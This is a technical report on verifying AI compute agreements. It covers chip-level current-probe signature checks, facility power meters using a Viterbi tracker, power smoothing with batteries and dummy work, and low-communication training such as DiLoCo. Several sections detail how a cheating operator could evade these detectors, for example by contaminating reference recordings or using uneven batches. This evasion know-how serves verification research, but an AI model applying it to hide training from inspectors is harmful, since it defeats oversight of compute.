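The false-alarm figure also comes mostly from idle time, which made up 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. Decode made up less than half an hour, and there was no prefill. The monitor raised no alarm during decode, but the test was so short that the true rate could be as high as about six false alarms an hour.

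The gap between permitted and prohibited work was narrow as well. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while co-location, honest training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The alarm threshold was 0.629. The hardest run to catch, a co-location run with unthrottled training, had a lowest score of 0.658. The monitor caught every window of that run, but a cheater who could measure the scores might not need to lower them much.

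### When the reference recording is wrong

The check is only as good as the reference recordings it learns from and those used to set its threshold. When Kimpson left idling out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. When he left out prefill, it flagged all of it. He calls these loud failures because the verifier can see from the constant alarms that something is wrong.

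Other mistakes cause no extra alarms. In one test, Kimpson fitted the forest to decode alone but set the threshold using both decode and idling. Idling was so unlike the data the forest was fitted to that the threshold rose to 0.786. The monitor then missed every window of co-location. It raised no more alarms on declared work than the correctly built monitor did, so a verifier who judged it by those alarms would have thought it was working.

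A dishonest operator could cause a silent failure by training during the reference recording. The threshold is set so that about 5% of the calibration windows score above it. If training makes up just over 5% of those windows, the threshold rises into the range of training scores. Eighteen windows, about a minute and a half of training, were enough to reduce detection of the hardest co-location run from 100% to zero.

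If training contaminates the other part of the reference, the forest instead learns to treat it as normal. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of the examples, the monitor missed all of a separate full fine-tuning run, though it still caught LoRA. Hiding the hardest co-location run this way took about 60% contamination.

The verifier therefore has to be sure that the operator isn't training during the recording. Arms inspectors have a similar problem when they compare a nuclear warhead with a template, because they first need to know that the template is genuine. Scher and Thiergart don't know how much access inspectors would need for this. They suggest that inspectors might have to live on site and have limited contact with their home country, to protect the operator's secrets.

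One visit would probably not be enough to record a reference. Kimpson found that when the reference came from a few minutes of a single day, the test flagged 29% of decode from other days, even though the work was the same. His main reference avoided this problem by combining recordings from several sessions.

A verifier can test the monitor by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off. This test would have exposed the monitor that Kimpson fitted to decode alone, which flagged only 0.17% of honest training. The monitor with the contaminated threshold would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99.6% of honest training, even though it missed the hardest co-location run completely.

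Honest training is too easy a test, because it looks much less like the declared work than well-hidden training does. Kimpson recommends test jobs that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work would. To test the monitor properly, the verifier would then need convincing disguises of its own. This removes part of the method's main advantage, which is that a verifier can build the monitor without examples of disguised training. A cheater might also find a disguise closer to the declared work than any the verifier had tried.

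### Looking for training or looking for a mismatch

Kimpson compared his check with classifiers like those Gargiulo and Kulp built. The table shows how often each one caught the hardest co-location run and how often it wrongly flagged declared decode.

| Detector | What it learned from | Hidden training caught | Declared decode flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Declared work only | 100% | 0.6% |
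| Classifier | Declared work, honest training, disguises and non-AI work | 100% | 1.5% |
| Classifier without disguises | Declared work, honest training and non-AI work | 100% | 5.3% |
| Classifier without the declared jobs | Other training, inference and non-AI work on the same chip | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The classifiers did well when they had learned from recordings of the declared work on the chip they were monitoring. Without those recordings, the classifier missed nearly all the hidden training, even though it had learned from other recordings made with the same GPU and probe. A verifier may therefore need trustworthy recordings from the operator's machines whichever design it chooses.

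Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published data and applied it to his own recordings. The version trained with disguised examples caught all three co-location runs, but it also flagged 100% of honest prefill as training. The version trained only on honest examples flagged 2.4% of prefill and completely missed one co-location run. Much of the disguised training consists of inference, so labeling it all as training may have led the classifier to mistake inference for training. The rebuilt classifier was 91% accurate on the original data, compared with 97% for the published one, so the published one might do somewhat better.

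A classifier's alarm indicates that the chip is training, while an alarm from the signature check indicates only that the chip is doing something undeclared. The signature check's score can't distinguish training from a physics simulation. In Kimpson's tests, undeclared non-AI work kept the signature check in alarm 99.8% of the time, while his classifier raised no alarm. An operator might set off the signature check through an honest mistake or a legitimate change to a job, so Kimpson treats its alarm as grounds for an investigation, not as proof of a violation.

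That makes the signature check a better fit for a treaty that requires operators to declare all their work than for a public cloud, where thousands of tenants run new programs every day. Even under a treaty, inspectors would need access again whenever the operator introduced a job with a new signature. Scher and Thiergart hope this would be manageable because a few popular models would account for most inference. Kimpson did not test how the reference would grow for an operator serving many models under a changing load.

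Both studies used an H200 from Amodo Design, so their results cover one type of chip and possibly a single machine. Neither measured a GPU training together with others. In a large run, sharding would shorten each chip's updates, and each chip would spend some time waiting for others. Those waits might make training easier to recognize or might hide the updates among other quiet periods.

A more important limitation is that Kimpson did not adapt his disguises to the detector or test diluted LoRA, the disguise that had worked best in earlier studies. Baker and colleagues had already suggested in 2025 that an operator might compress a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its expected signature, and called for research into whether this was possible. Because software can't forge a coil's readings, the cheater has to change the computation itself, but neither study shows how far a well-funded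 cheater could take those changes.

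## Simulated tests of a power meter for a whole facility

Putting a current probe on every AI chip could take millions of sensors. A single meter on a building's main supply would be much easier to install and guard, but it would measure only the combined power of thousands of chips. It might take only ten readings a second, compared with ten million for Gargiulo and Kulp's probe. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues ask whether such a meter could detect a large training run. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they tested their method on simulated ones.

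### The rhythm of synchronous training

In each step of a synchronous training run, all the chips draw high power while they compute, then less while they exchange gradients. These swings add up, so the power of the whole facility rises and falls with every step. If a step takes one second, the swing repeats at 1 hertz (Hz). A graph of how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency then has a narrow peak at 1 Hz, which engineers call a line.

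Grid engineers already study these swings because they can disturb the power supply. In *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) describe training loads that swing by tens of megawatts at 0.05 to 1 Hz. They expect smaller swings from inference, which may involve fewer synchronized servers.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated training with a power model that Ko and Zhu (2025) built for grid studies in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In each simulated run, training steps repeat at 0.5–1.5 Hz. Power is high for 55–80% of each step, then drops by about 30% on average. One main run uses 90% of the facility's AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the permitted version of the facility, inference replaces the main run and the eight smaller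 jobs stay.

Kimpson and colleagues added one feature, a training cadence that varies over time. One overheated GPU or congested link can slow the entire run, since the other chips wait for it. They cite reports of such faults cutting training speed by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. The spectral line then moves up and down in frequency, so a test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency finds only a broad one.

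### Following a line that moves

Their detector, a Viterbi tracker, follows the line as it moves. Researchers developed the technique for sonar and later used it to search for gravitational waves. It processes each five-minute recording, or window, in three stages:

1. **Spectrogram.** The tracker cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency in each frame. It searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, which it divides into 23 narrow bins.
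2. **Contrast map.** It divides the strength in each bin by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A bin of typical strength gets a contrast of 0, and one 20 times as strong gets 3.0.
3. **Best path.** It picks one bin in each frame so that the path has as much contrast as possible without jumping around. Each move to a neighboring bin costs one point.

The score is the best path's average per frame:

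V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ].

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the bin chosen in frame j, and L is that bin's contrast. The first sum adds up the contrast along the path, and the second counts the bins it moves through. The penalty λ is 1, and "max" means the highest value of any path. The tracker doesn't have to check all of the roughly 10⁴⁹ possible paths, because it keeps only the best route to each bin as it moves from frame to frame.

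Suppose a line is 20 times the median strength and moves by one bin between every pair of frames. A path that follows it gains 3.0 points per frame and loses about 1, so it scores about 2.0. A path that stays in one bin meets the line only briefly and scores close to zero. Inference also produces a best path, but that path only links random fluctuations. In one example it scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that 1% of permitted windows would exceed it.

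When the operator did not try to hide training, the tracker caught every simulated training run with little or moderate wandering and 96% of those that wandered most. A simpler test, which looks for a peak at a fixed frequency, caught 98% of runs with no wandering but only 59% with slight wandering and 23% with moderate wandering. Kimpson and colleagues also built a benchmark that used the average spectrum of both kinds of facility, which a real verifier would not have. It caught every run, so the tracker came within four percentage points of it.

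These rates come from 200 training windows and 200 permitted ones at each setting. At a 1% false-alarm rate, only two permitted windows can set off the alarm, so the threshold depends on a few extreme cases and the reported rates are less precise than they look.

### How good the meter has to be

The tracker needs at least two power readings per second. At one per second, detection fell to 33%, because the readings are too far apart to capture a cycle that lasts about one second. Rahman and Tajdari's once-a-second chip telemetry would therefore be too slow for this method.

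Two readings per second are enough only because the simulated meter doesn't filter out fast fluctuations. At that rate, a line at 1.3 Hz shows up at a false frequency of 0.7 Hz, where the tracker can still find it. A meter that filtered out frequencies above half its reading rate would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the entire search range.

Each reading also has to average the power over no more than half a second. A half-second average kept detection at 94%, but a one-second average cut it to 32%. If a training step lasts one second, a one-second average always covers one full cycle, so the rise and fall in power cancel out.

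The last requirement is that the equipment between the chips and the meter must not suppress the cadence. Removing half the swing near that frequency hardly affected detection, but removing nearly all of it around 1 Hz reduced detection to 45–63%. Ordinary power supplies seem unlikely to do this. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) cites an estimate that they limit a facility's fastest power changes to about 50 milliseconds, much shorter than a one-second cycle. A battery large enough to flatten the whole load could erase the line, but the simulations did not test that case.

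Utilities already monitor the grid with suitable instruments called phasor measurement units, which commonly report 30 or 60 times a second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum et al., 2026) rates them highly effective for slow oscillations of roughly 0.1 to 2 Hz. A verifier would still need a meter that the operator couldn't tamper with, installed where it measured only the facility being checked.

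### Eight ways to disguise the schedule

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated a cheater who knows the detection method, its threshold and the meter's specification, which is a more demanding assumption than most of the chip-level tests made. The cheater can change the training schedule but can't tamper with the meter.

The simulations covered eight categories of disguise, each at several strengths. The table shows the lowest detection rate for each category at a 1% false-alarm rate. Throughput cost is the extra machine time needed to process the same number of tokens, so 159% means training takes 2.59 times as long.

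| What the operator changes | Lowest share of windows caught | Throughput cost |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work per step | 27% | About zero |
| Pauses between steps | 76% | 159% |
| Slow drift in the cadence | 97% | 356% at one strong setting |
| Timing of step boundaries | 100% | Not measured |
| Cadence, within the search range | 100% | Not measured |
| Sharpness of the power swings | 100% | Not measured |
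| Depth of the low-power phase | 100% | Not measured separately |
| Main run's share of the power | 100% | Not measured |

When the test follows the line instead of checking fixed frequencies, seven of the eight disguises leave at least three-quarters of windows detectable. Seven of the eight could hide a large share of windows from the fixed-frequency tests. Varying the work per step, for example, hid 88% of windows from those tests without reducing throughput.

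The dilution result in the table's last row is less reassuring than it looks, because when the main run's share of the power fell, the difference went to small training and fine-tuning jobs, which have lines of their own. A company with a chatbot business would more naturally dilute training with inference. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues mixed a training run with an equal share of unrelated work, and three other classifiers detected the training every time. They did not test smaller shares of training in that way.

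Only strong variation in the work per step hid most windows from the tracker. Kimpson and colleagues tried two versions, which hid 55% and 73% of windows while keeping the chips busy with real training. Milder variation hid at most 5%. A more thorough tracker combines the evidence from all possible paths instead of using only the best one. In a new set of simulations, it raised detection from 45% to 61% for the first version and from 28% to 36% for the second, so most of the concealment remained.

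Kimpson and colleagues tested each disguise alone and searched only a limited range of schedules. A cheater with time to experiment could combine disguises or look for a better one, so detection rates against such a cheater may be lower than these.

### What uneven steps cost in learning

Uneven steps don't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from each token. Each training step uses a batch of examples to estimate the best direction for changing the weights. A larger batch makes the estimate less noisy, which helps a great deal at first. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the estimate is already good and most of the extra examples are wasted.

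Kimpson and colleagues use a standard approximation:

progress per step = B / (B + B_noise).

B is the amount of data in the batch, and B_noise measures how noisy the estimates are. Progress is expressed as a fraction of what the model would gain from a perfect estimate. In the small training runs, B_noise was about 14 units of data and an ordinary batch contained 8, so an ordinary step makes 8/(8 + 14), or 0.36, of the maximum progress. A step with eight times as much data makes 0.82, which is only 2.3 times the progress.

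Uneven batches make less progress from the same amount of data, even if their average size stays the same. Two ordinary steps of 8 units make 0.73 of progress between them, while a step of 1 unit followed by one of 15 makes only 0.58, about 20% less. Small batches use data more efficiently, but not by enough to offset the inefficiency of the large ones.

Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens, then calculated how many more tokens disguised training needed than honest training to reach the same loss. The version that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more, partly because its batches were about three times as large on average. The version that hid 73% kept the average batch at its usual size and needed 93% more. After they tuned the training settings separately for honest and disguised training, the 93% figure fell to 81%.

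A sensible cheater would ignore the first version, which hides less and requires more extra computation. The relevant overhead is therefore 81–93%, not the full 93–267% range. This would nearly double the computation a run needs, and it is far above the 20% overhead that Scher and Thiergart thought a state could tolerate.

The overhead for a frontier model could be quite different, because it depends on how the run's batches compare with the critical batch size. If ordinary batches are far below that size, uneven ones waste little. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, questions whether gradient noise reliably indicates the critical batch size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* adds that a common noise-based estimate can be too low by orders of magnitude.

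The formula also underestimated the overhead in Kimpson and colleagues' own experiment, predicting 163% for the version that they measured at 267%. They measured the 81–93% overhead directly, but any extrapolation to a model thousands of times larger relies on the formula.

The critical batch size also grows during a run, rising quickly from a small value and then leveling off. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* found this trend in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. A disguise might therefore reduce training efficiency more early in a run than later, which a single short experiment can't show.

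### Evidence over a whole day

One day of a training run contains 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues combine them with a test that can raise an alarm at any moment without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm.

For each new window, the test finds p, which is roughly the share of 5,000 simulated permitted windows that scored at least as high. It converts p into a multiplier:

e = 1 / (2√p).

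A window in the top 1% has a multiplier of 5, and one that beats all 5,000 has a multiplier of about 35. A window in the middle of the range has a multiplier of 0.71, which is slight evidence against training. The test multiplies the multipliers together as the day goes on and raises an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000. Two windows with the highest possible multiplier would be enough to raise an alarm within ten minutes.

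During permitted work, the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window. If the windows are independent, the chance that it reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%, which is consistent with that limit.

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated 200 day-long runs with each version of uneven work.

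| Time observed | Caught, version hiding 55% of windows | Caught, version hiding 73% of windows |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 68% | 44% |
| Six hours | 100% | 75% |
| One day | 100% | **87%** |

The combined test catches most of these runs because even a well-disguised run usually produces high scores more often than permitted work does. Over a day, those occasional high scores outweigh the many ordinary ones.

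In some runs, high scores are too rare to offset the low ones. If most of a run's windows look just like permitted work and shrink the product at the usual rate, then by a rough calculation, about one window in 20 would need the highest possible multiplier just to stop the product from falling. In 25 of the 200 best-hidden runs, the product did not grow on average, so this test would not catch them even if it ran for months.

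How easily a run can be detected also depends on its cadence, which stayed fixed all day in each simulation. The 87% detection rate is an average over randomly drawn cadences, but a real cheater could choose one that is hard to detect. The rate against a well-informed cheater could therefore be much lower.

### How closely the simulation matches a real facility

The training half of the simulation has some support. Ko and Zhu took its settings from published measurements, and researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta told them that the resulting profiles matched their experience. But Ko and Zhu had no private facility data to test the profiles against numerically. Nearly all simulation studies of such oscillations also use synthetic power profiles or ones derived from computer telemetry, according to Cheerla's review of 160 documents on how data centers behave as electrical loads.

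Testing a single GPU can't settle the question either. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cadence changed the power draw of one busy A100 by only about 0.4%, because a chip training alone has no communication phase. They plan to measure a group of GPUs with an external meter.

Measurements from a real data center provide a partial check on these simulations. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) examined about a year of power data from a 100-megawatt site in the utility Dominion Energy's territory. It found rhythmic swings of 10–15 megawatts, which grid operators had at first mistaken for grid instability. Clear lines can therefore reach a meter outside the building, though some of the recorded lines wandered.

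However, the most common line in that record was at 0.2 Hz, below the range the tracker searches. Mishra and colleagues also recorded lines at 0.4 and 0.7 Hz, but they didn't identify the computing jobs behind any of the lines. The site therefore shows that data centers can produce the right kind of signal, but it doesn't show that training produced it.

Frontier training may often be too slow for the current tracker. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives step times of one to ten seconds, which put the main line between 0.1 and 1 Hz. Scher and Thiergart estimate that Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds per batch, which would put its main line at 0.16 Hz. A slow rhythm also produces weaker lines at multiples of its frequency, and some of these might fall within the search range, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test such slow runs. A verifier could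 search lower frequencies by using longer frames, though a line's frequency would have more time to change within each frame.

The inference half of the simulation has weaker support. Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues designed their own model, a steady load with occasional bursts for prefill and random fluctuations. They deliberately made the fluctuations larger than many independent servers would produce together. But they assumed that the load has no regular rhythm, and the tracker depends on that assumption more than on the amount of noise.

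Measurements from smaller systems suggest that the assumption can fail. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded power during 405 inference runs on one to four GPUs. When the number of requests in progress was kept fixed, many requests started and finished together, and the next group then replaced them. Power therefore rose and fell in a cycle about as long as the average request. If each answer had 128 tokens and each token took 10 milliseconds, the cycle would last about 1.3 seconds, well within the tracker's range. Real users ask for answers of different lengths at different times, which would probably blur the cycle. It might remain clear when a company processes a large batch of similar documents.

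### Innocent work with a regular rhythm

The tracker detects a rhythm, which workloads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that have a cycle similar to training's but don't train a model, including a non-AI program that repeats the same work, a chip's power controller and a service whose requests arrive in waves. They tested three classifiers that used more features of the power trace than the tracker does. All three perfectly separated honest training from ordinary inference, but each also flagged at least 97% of the windows from each of the five simulated loads as training.

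One of the five loads performs every part of a training step and then discards the new weights. Its power trace is the same as training's, so no power meter could tell the two apart. A cheater has no reason to run this decoy, but honest operators may well run some of the other four loads.

The power controller is a real example, since Kimpson and colleagues measured a line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz on a single A100 that came from the chip's power management. This line may matter less in a large facility because the controllers don't act in unison. Going from one chip to 10,000, a synchronized training swing would grow 10,000-fold, while the combined swing from the controllers would grow only about 100-fold.

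Watching for longer could make the problem worse. A faint but persistent rhythm in permitted work would push many windows slightly above the simulated norm, and the day-long test would add up these small excesses just as it does for faint training, so the 0.1% limit on false alarms would no longer hold. A verifier could reduce this risk by setting the threshold from recordings of the actual facility, if it knew no training was under way at the time. It could also ignore a list of spectral lines known to have causes other than training, as gravitational-wave researchers do with known noise, but a cheater who knew the list could try to hide training at one of those frequencies.

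Small training jobs and fine-tuning also produce lines, which is a further difficulty if the rules permit some training. The tracker doesn't measure how much computation a run uses, and total energy sets only a loose upper limit on it. An alarm from the tracker would be a reason to inspect, like an alarm from the signature check.

Finally, the method covers only training in which the chips work in synchronous steps. Kimpson and colleagues did not test asynchronous training, and groups of chips that rarely synchronize might not produce a shared line. Their model also leaves out reinforcement learning.

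## Power smoothing installed for ordinary engineering reasons

A facility may still be training models even if its power draw shows no training rhythm. Operators of large clusters now pay to flatten their load because the swings can damage grid equipment, and flattening also removes the rhythm that a facility meter is meant to detect.

### Why grid operators object to the swings

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports power readings from a large training job at Microsoft. The chips used close to their rated maximum power while computing, and their power use could fall nearly to idle while they exchanged gradients. The fluctuations were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Unlike the record from the 100-megawatt site in Dominion Energy's territory, these readings come from a load that the engineers knew was training.

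The swing can be much deeper than the 30% that Ko and Zhu assumed. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. Even a fast gas turbine can change its output by only about 10–20 MW per minute, so power stations can't follow a load that swings by 28 MW every few seconds.

Resonance is another danger, because a load that pulses at a natural frequency of the grid or its generators can build up a large oscillation. Long transmission lines have natural frequencies below 1 Hz, neighboring generators can swing against each other at 1–2.5 Hz, and turbine shafts twist at about 7 Hz and above. Ko and Zhu simulated seven one-gigawatt data centers on a simplified model of the western North American grid, and the grid's frequency swung by up to 0.2 Hz, the full width of its normal range. But the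 model already had unstable modes near 1 Hz, so a real grid might respond less.

Utilities therefore limit how fast a large load may rise or fall, how far it may vary from moment to moment and how much it may fluctuate at critical frequencies. The limits differ from place to place. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued an alert in May 2026 after observing "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

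In the alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC asks grid companies to find out each computing site's fastest expected power change and what the site is for, with training and inference as separate categories. NERC also asks them to install recorders that run continuously. The companies must report what they have done, but the actions are not mandatory. A verifier could compare what an operator told the utility with what it declared under a treaty. The recorders would help less if they measured the load only after the operator had smoothed it.

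### Dummy work

The quickest remedy to deploy is software that runs pointless calculations on a chip whenever the real work pauses. Microsoft's version, Firefly, checks each chip's activity every millisecond and starts extra matrix multiplications when activity drops below a set level. That is fast enough for the whole 0.2–3 Hz range. Firefly can hold a chip at its full rated power and slows training by less than 5%, but it wastes energy and uses some of the host computer's resources.

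*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler program at Meta, which runs a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. The program runs all the time and backs off when its own instructions begin to take longer, a sign that training needs the same circuits. It can draw almost 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. On a region-scale training cluster, it eliminated the pulses. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software that the company uses on real training jobs.

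### Power floors in the chip

NVIDIA built a version of this into the GB200. The operator sets how fast the chip's power may rise and fall, its minimum power during a job, and how long it stays at that minimum after work stops. In a simulation based on the Microsoft readings, a minimum of 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%.

The floor can't go above 90%, and brief peaks can reach 110%, so power can still vary by about 20%. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the chip's controls alone could not keep it within that limit. The controls also wear out with use. Choukse and colleagues consider their expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, while Oracle estimates it at one to two years and calls the feature impractical in the long term.

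A verifier might still detect the rhythm despite a power floor like this. Raising the low phase from 70% to 90% of full power removes two-thirds of the swing, but in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the tracker performed poorly only when nearly all of the swing was gone.

### The energy a store must exchange

Dummy work and power floors waste energy to fill the low phases. A capacitor or battery can instead charge during the low phases and discharge during the high ones. The energy that it exchanges in each cycle is

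energy = d × (1 − d) × swing × cycle length,

where d is the share of the cycle spent at high power.

Suppose a run draws 100 MW for 0.7 seconds and 70 MW for the next 0.3 seconds, a 30% swing at 1 Hz. Its average draw is 91 MW. To hold the grid's supply at that level, the energy store has to deliver 9 MW for 0.7 seconds and then absorb 21 MW for 0.3 seconds. Each amount is 6.3 megajoules, or 1.75 kilowatt-hours, about a thirtieth of what an electric car's battery holds.

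The difficult part is the power, because the electronics have to handle 21 MW and the store has to complete 86,400 cycles a day. If the store lost a tenth of the energy in each cycle, the loss would average 0.63 MW, less than 1% of what the run draws.

Slower training steps require more energy storage. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each step for Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds. At that length, smoothing the same swing requires 39 megajoules.

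### Capacitors and batteries

NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes rack power supplies whose capacitors take up about half the volume and store 65 joules per GPU. In a test on a rack training a language model, the power supplies cut peak draw from the grid by 30% and removed most of the rapid variation.

These capacitors would be too small for the example, according to the formula. At Meta's ratio of chips to power, a 100 MW run has about 55,000 GPUs, so it needs about 114 joules per GPU at 1 Hz and about 700 joules per GPU for the 6.2-second step. The capacitors would cover a little over half of the smaller requirement and less than a tenth of the larger one. They suit fast fluctuations, and NVIDIA also uses a power cap at the start of a job and a "power burner" at the end.

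Batteries can handle slower swings. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that combines a battery with a passive filter and sits between a rack and its power supply. In tests, it kept the change in grid power below 10% of the rack's rating per second, a limit they chose. The parts cost about $3,500. At the same price per watt, equipping a 100 MW run would cost $35 million, which they put at less than 1.25% of the cost of current AI racks. On a two-GPU job, the prototype used 19% less energy than dummy work.

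Their design reduces a power swing in proportion to its frequency. By their formula, a 1 Hz swing shrinks about 63-fold, so the 30 MW swing in the example would shrink to about 0.5 MW. A swing that repeats every 22 seconds, like the largest dips in one of their test recordings, shrinks only about threefold.

A very sensitive meter might therefore still detect the line. The tracker compares each frequency with its neighbors, and the battery weakens those too. But cooling equipment and other loads outside the racks would add fluctuations that the battery doesn't touch, and these might hide what remains of the line.

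An operator can also put one large battery where the site meets the grid. That protects the grid but leaves the building's power equipment exposed to the swings, so Choukse and colleagues prefer storage in or beside the racks, as do Jensen and colleagues. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes plans to combine capacitors and batteries in the company's next generation of power systems. Storage is probably moving closer to the chips, which makes verification harder.

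### Scheduling jobs to offset each other

In principle, an operator could also run several jobs so that one computes while another communicates. This needs no new equipment and wastes no energy, but the power swings of two jobs cancel only if the jobs keep the same cadence and stay out of step, and in practice cadences drift. Jobs with unrelated cadences offset each other only partly. The combined power of four equal jobs would typically swing about half as much as that of a single job of the same total size, and each job would still produce its own spectral line.

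Ko and Zhu found even less benefit in simulation. When they cut the largest job's share of the AI load from 90% to as little as 60% and gave the rest to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, the oscillation near 1 Hz weakened, but others grew near 0.5 and 1.8 Hz. A developer who devotes a whole cluster to one run has no second job to offset it. Inference could fill the pauses in training if it ran on the same chips. Some companies already share chips this way to save money.

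### What a flat profile tells a verifier

A flat power profile is weak evidence that a facility isn't training, because an honest operator's training run may produce one too. A cheater who installs a battery can point out that the utility wants steady loads, and a verifier can hardly ban equipment that protects the grid.

Dummy work also gives an operator an excuse for using extra energy. A total energy reading already puts only a weak limit on how much computation could be hidden, and the operator could now attribute another 10% or so to smoothing. A verifier outside the chip would struggle to prove that this extra energy all went to dummy work.

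Smoothing would be more suspicious at a site that declares only inference. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says that inference does not produce fluctuations like those of training, so an operator who only serves models has less reason to install smoothing. But owning the equipment is weak evidence of training, because NVIDIA ships it with its racks and Meta designed its cluster for either kind of work. An energy store that charges and discharges every second is much better evidence, because it shows that the load behind it is swinging.

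### Where to put the meter

Kimpson and colleagues suggest measuring the power between the store and the chips, where the rhythm is still present, or measuring the store itself. The second method works because

power to the chips = power from the grid + power from the store.

If the grid's share is constant, the store's output has to rise and fall with the load. In the example, it would alternate between delivering 9 MW and absorbing 21 MW, once a second. The verifier would need to find every store on the site and synchronize its meters to well within a second.

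The closer the smoothing is to the chips, the more meters this takes. The counts below are rough and assume a site built like Meta's, which has 60 main switchboards and 36 GPUs per rack.

| Where smoothing happens | Where the rhythm is still measurable | Meters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Site battery | Supply to each main switchboard | 60 |
| Battery beside each rack | Cable between battery unit and rack | About 2,300 |
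| Capacitors in rack power supplies | Direct-current wiring inside the rack | About 2,300 |
| Power floor or dummy work in the chip | Nowhere outside the chip, if smoothing is complete | Not applicable |

If the site uses a battery, a verifier could instead put one meter on the battery itself. Capacitors are sealed inside the power supplies, so the verifier would have to open the racks and measure the wiring downstream of them. The signal should be present there, because NVIDIA says that wiring is built to carry rapid changes in power.

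A verifier couldn't rely on the meters already in racks and would need to install its own. At Meta, each rack's power supply averages its readings over one second, which is too long to show a one-second cycle, and the monitoring system collects a value only every few seconds. The readings also run too high and come from the operator's equipment.

Circuit boards also carry small capacitors near each chip, where no verifier could fit a meter. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) says these capacitors absorb disturbances lasting microseconds to milliseconds. They act too briefly to hide a cycle in power draw that lasts a second or more.

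Dummy work and power floors are the more serious problem for the verifier because they change how much power the chip itself draws. If they completely fill the low-power phases, a power meter placed anywhere outside the chip can't recover the training cadence. A faster sensor might still distinguish real training from the filler. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe relies on rapid fluctuations and ignores the overall power level, but they did not test it on a chip that was smoothing its power in this way.

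A cloud provider checking a tenant could also turn off the GB200's power floor, which it can set from outside the tenant's software. It could do this on a few racks at a time, too few to disturb the grid, and see whether a rhythm appears in their power draw. But the tenant could hide the rhythm by running dummy work, and an operator who controls the whole facility could do the same or leave the floor on.

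## Training methods that communicate rarely

Batteries and dummy work hide the rhythm of training without changing how the model learns. Engineers have also developed training methods that let distant chips synchronize far less often. They wanted to train across several data centers and to keep going when hardware fails, but these methods also remove much of the network traffic that a verifier might look for.

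### Why ordinary training needs so much traffic

Developers usually split a large run by giving each of several groups of chips a copy of the model, an arrangement called data-parallel training. In each step, every group processes a different part of the batch and computes its own gradient. The groups then average their gradients, so they all make the same update and their copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until the average is ready.

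For a model with 70 billion parameters, a 16-bit gradient is 140 GB. Suppose two groups train this model together and each step takes 10 seconds. Each group has to send 140 GB to the other every step, an average of 14 GB per second in each direction throughout the run.

If the groups exchanged 140 GB only once every 500 steps, they would have 5,000 seconds (83 minutes) between exchanges, and the average data rate would fall to 28 MB per second, which a fast office internet connection can carry. But the two copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, so the groups would need a way to merge them without losing what each has learned.

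### The DiLoCo algorithm

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed the method that most later work builds on. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication. It uses two optimizers, an inner one for ordinary training steps and an outer one for merging:

1. All M groups start from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each group trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. The inner optimizer is AdamW, a common variant of Adam. H is the synchronization interval.
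3. Each group m now has different weights, θₘ, and calculates how far they have moved: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The groups exchange these differences and average them to get Δ. This is the only communication between groups.
5. The outer optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights. In the simplest version, new θ = θ − ηΔ, where η is the outer learning rate.
6. Every group replaces its weights with the new shared ones and returns to step 2.

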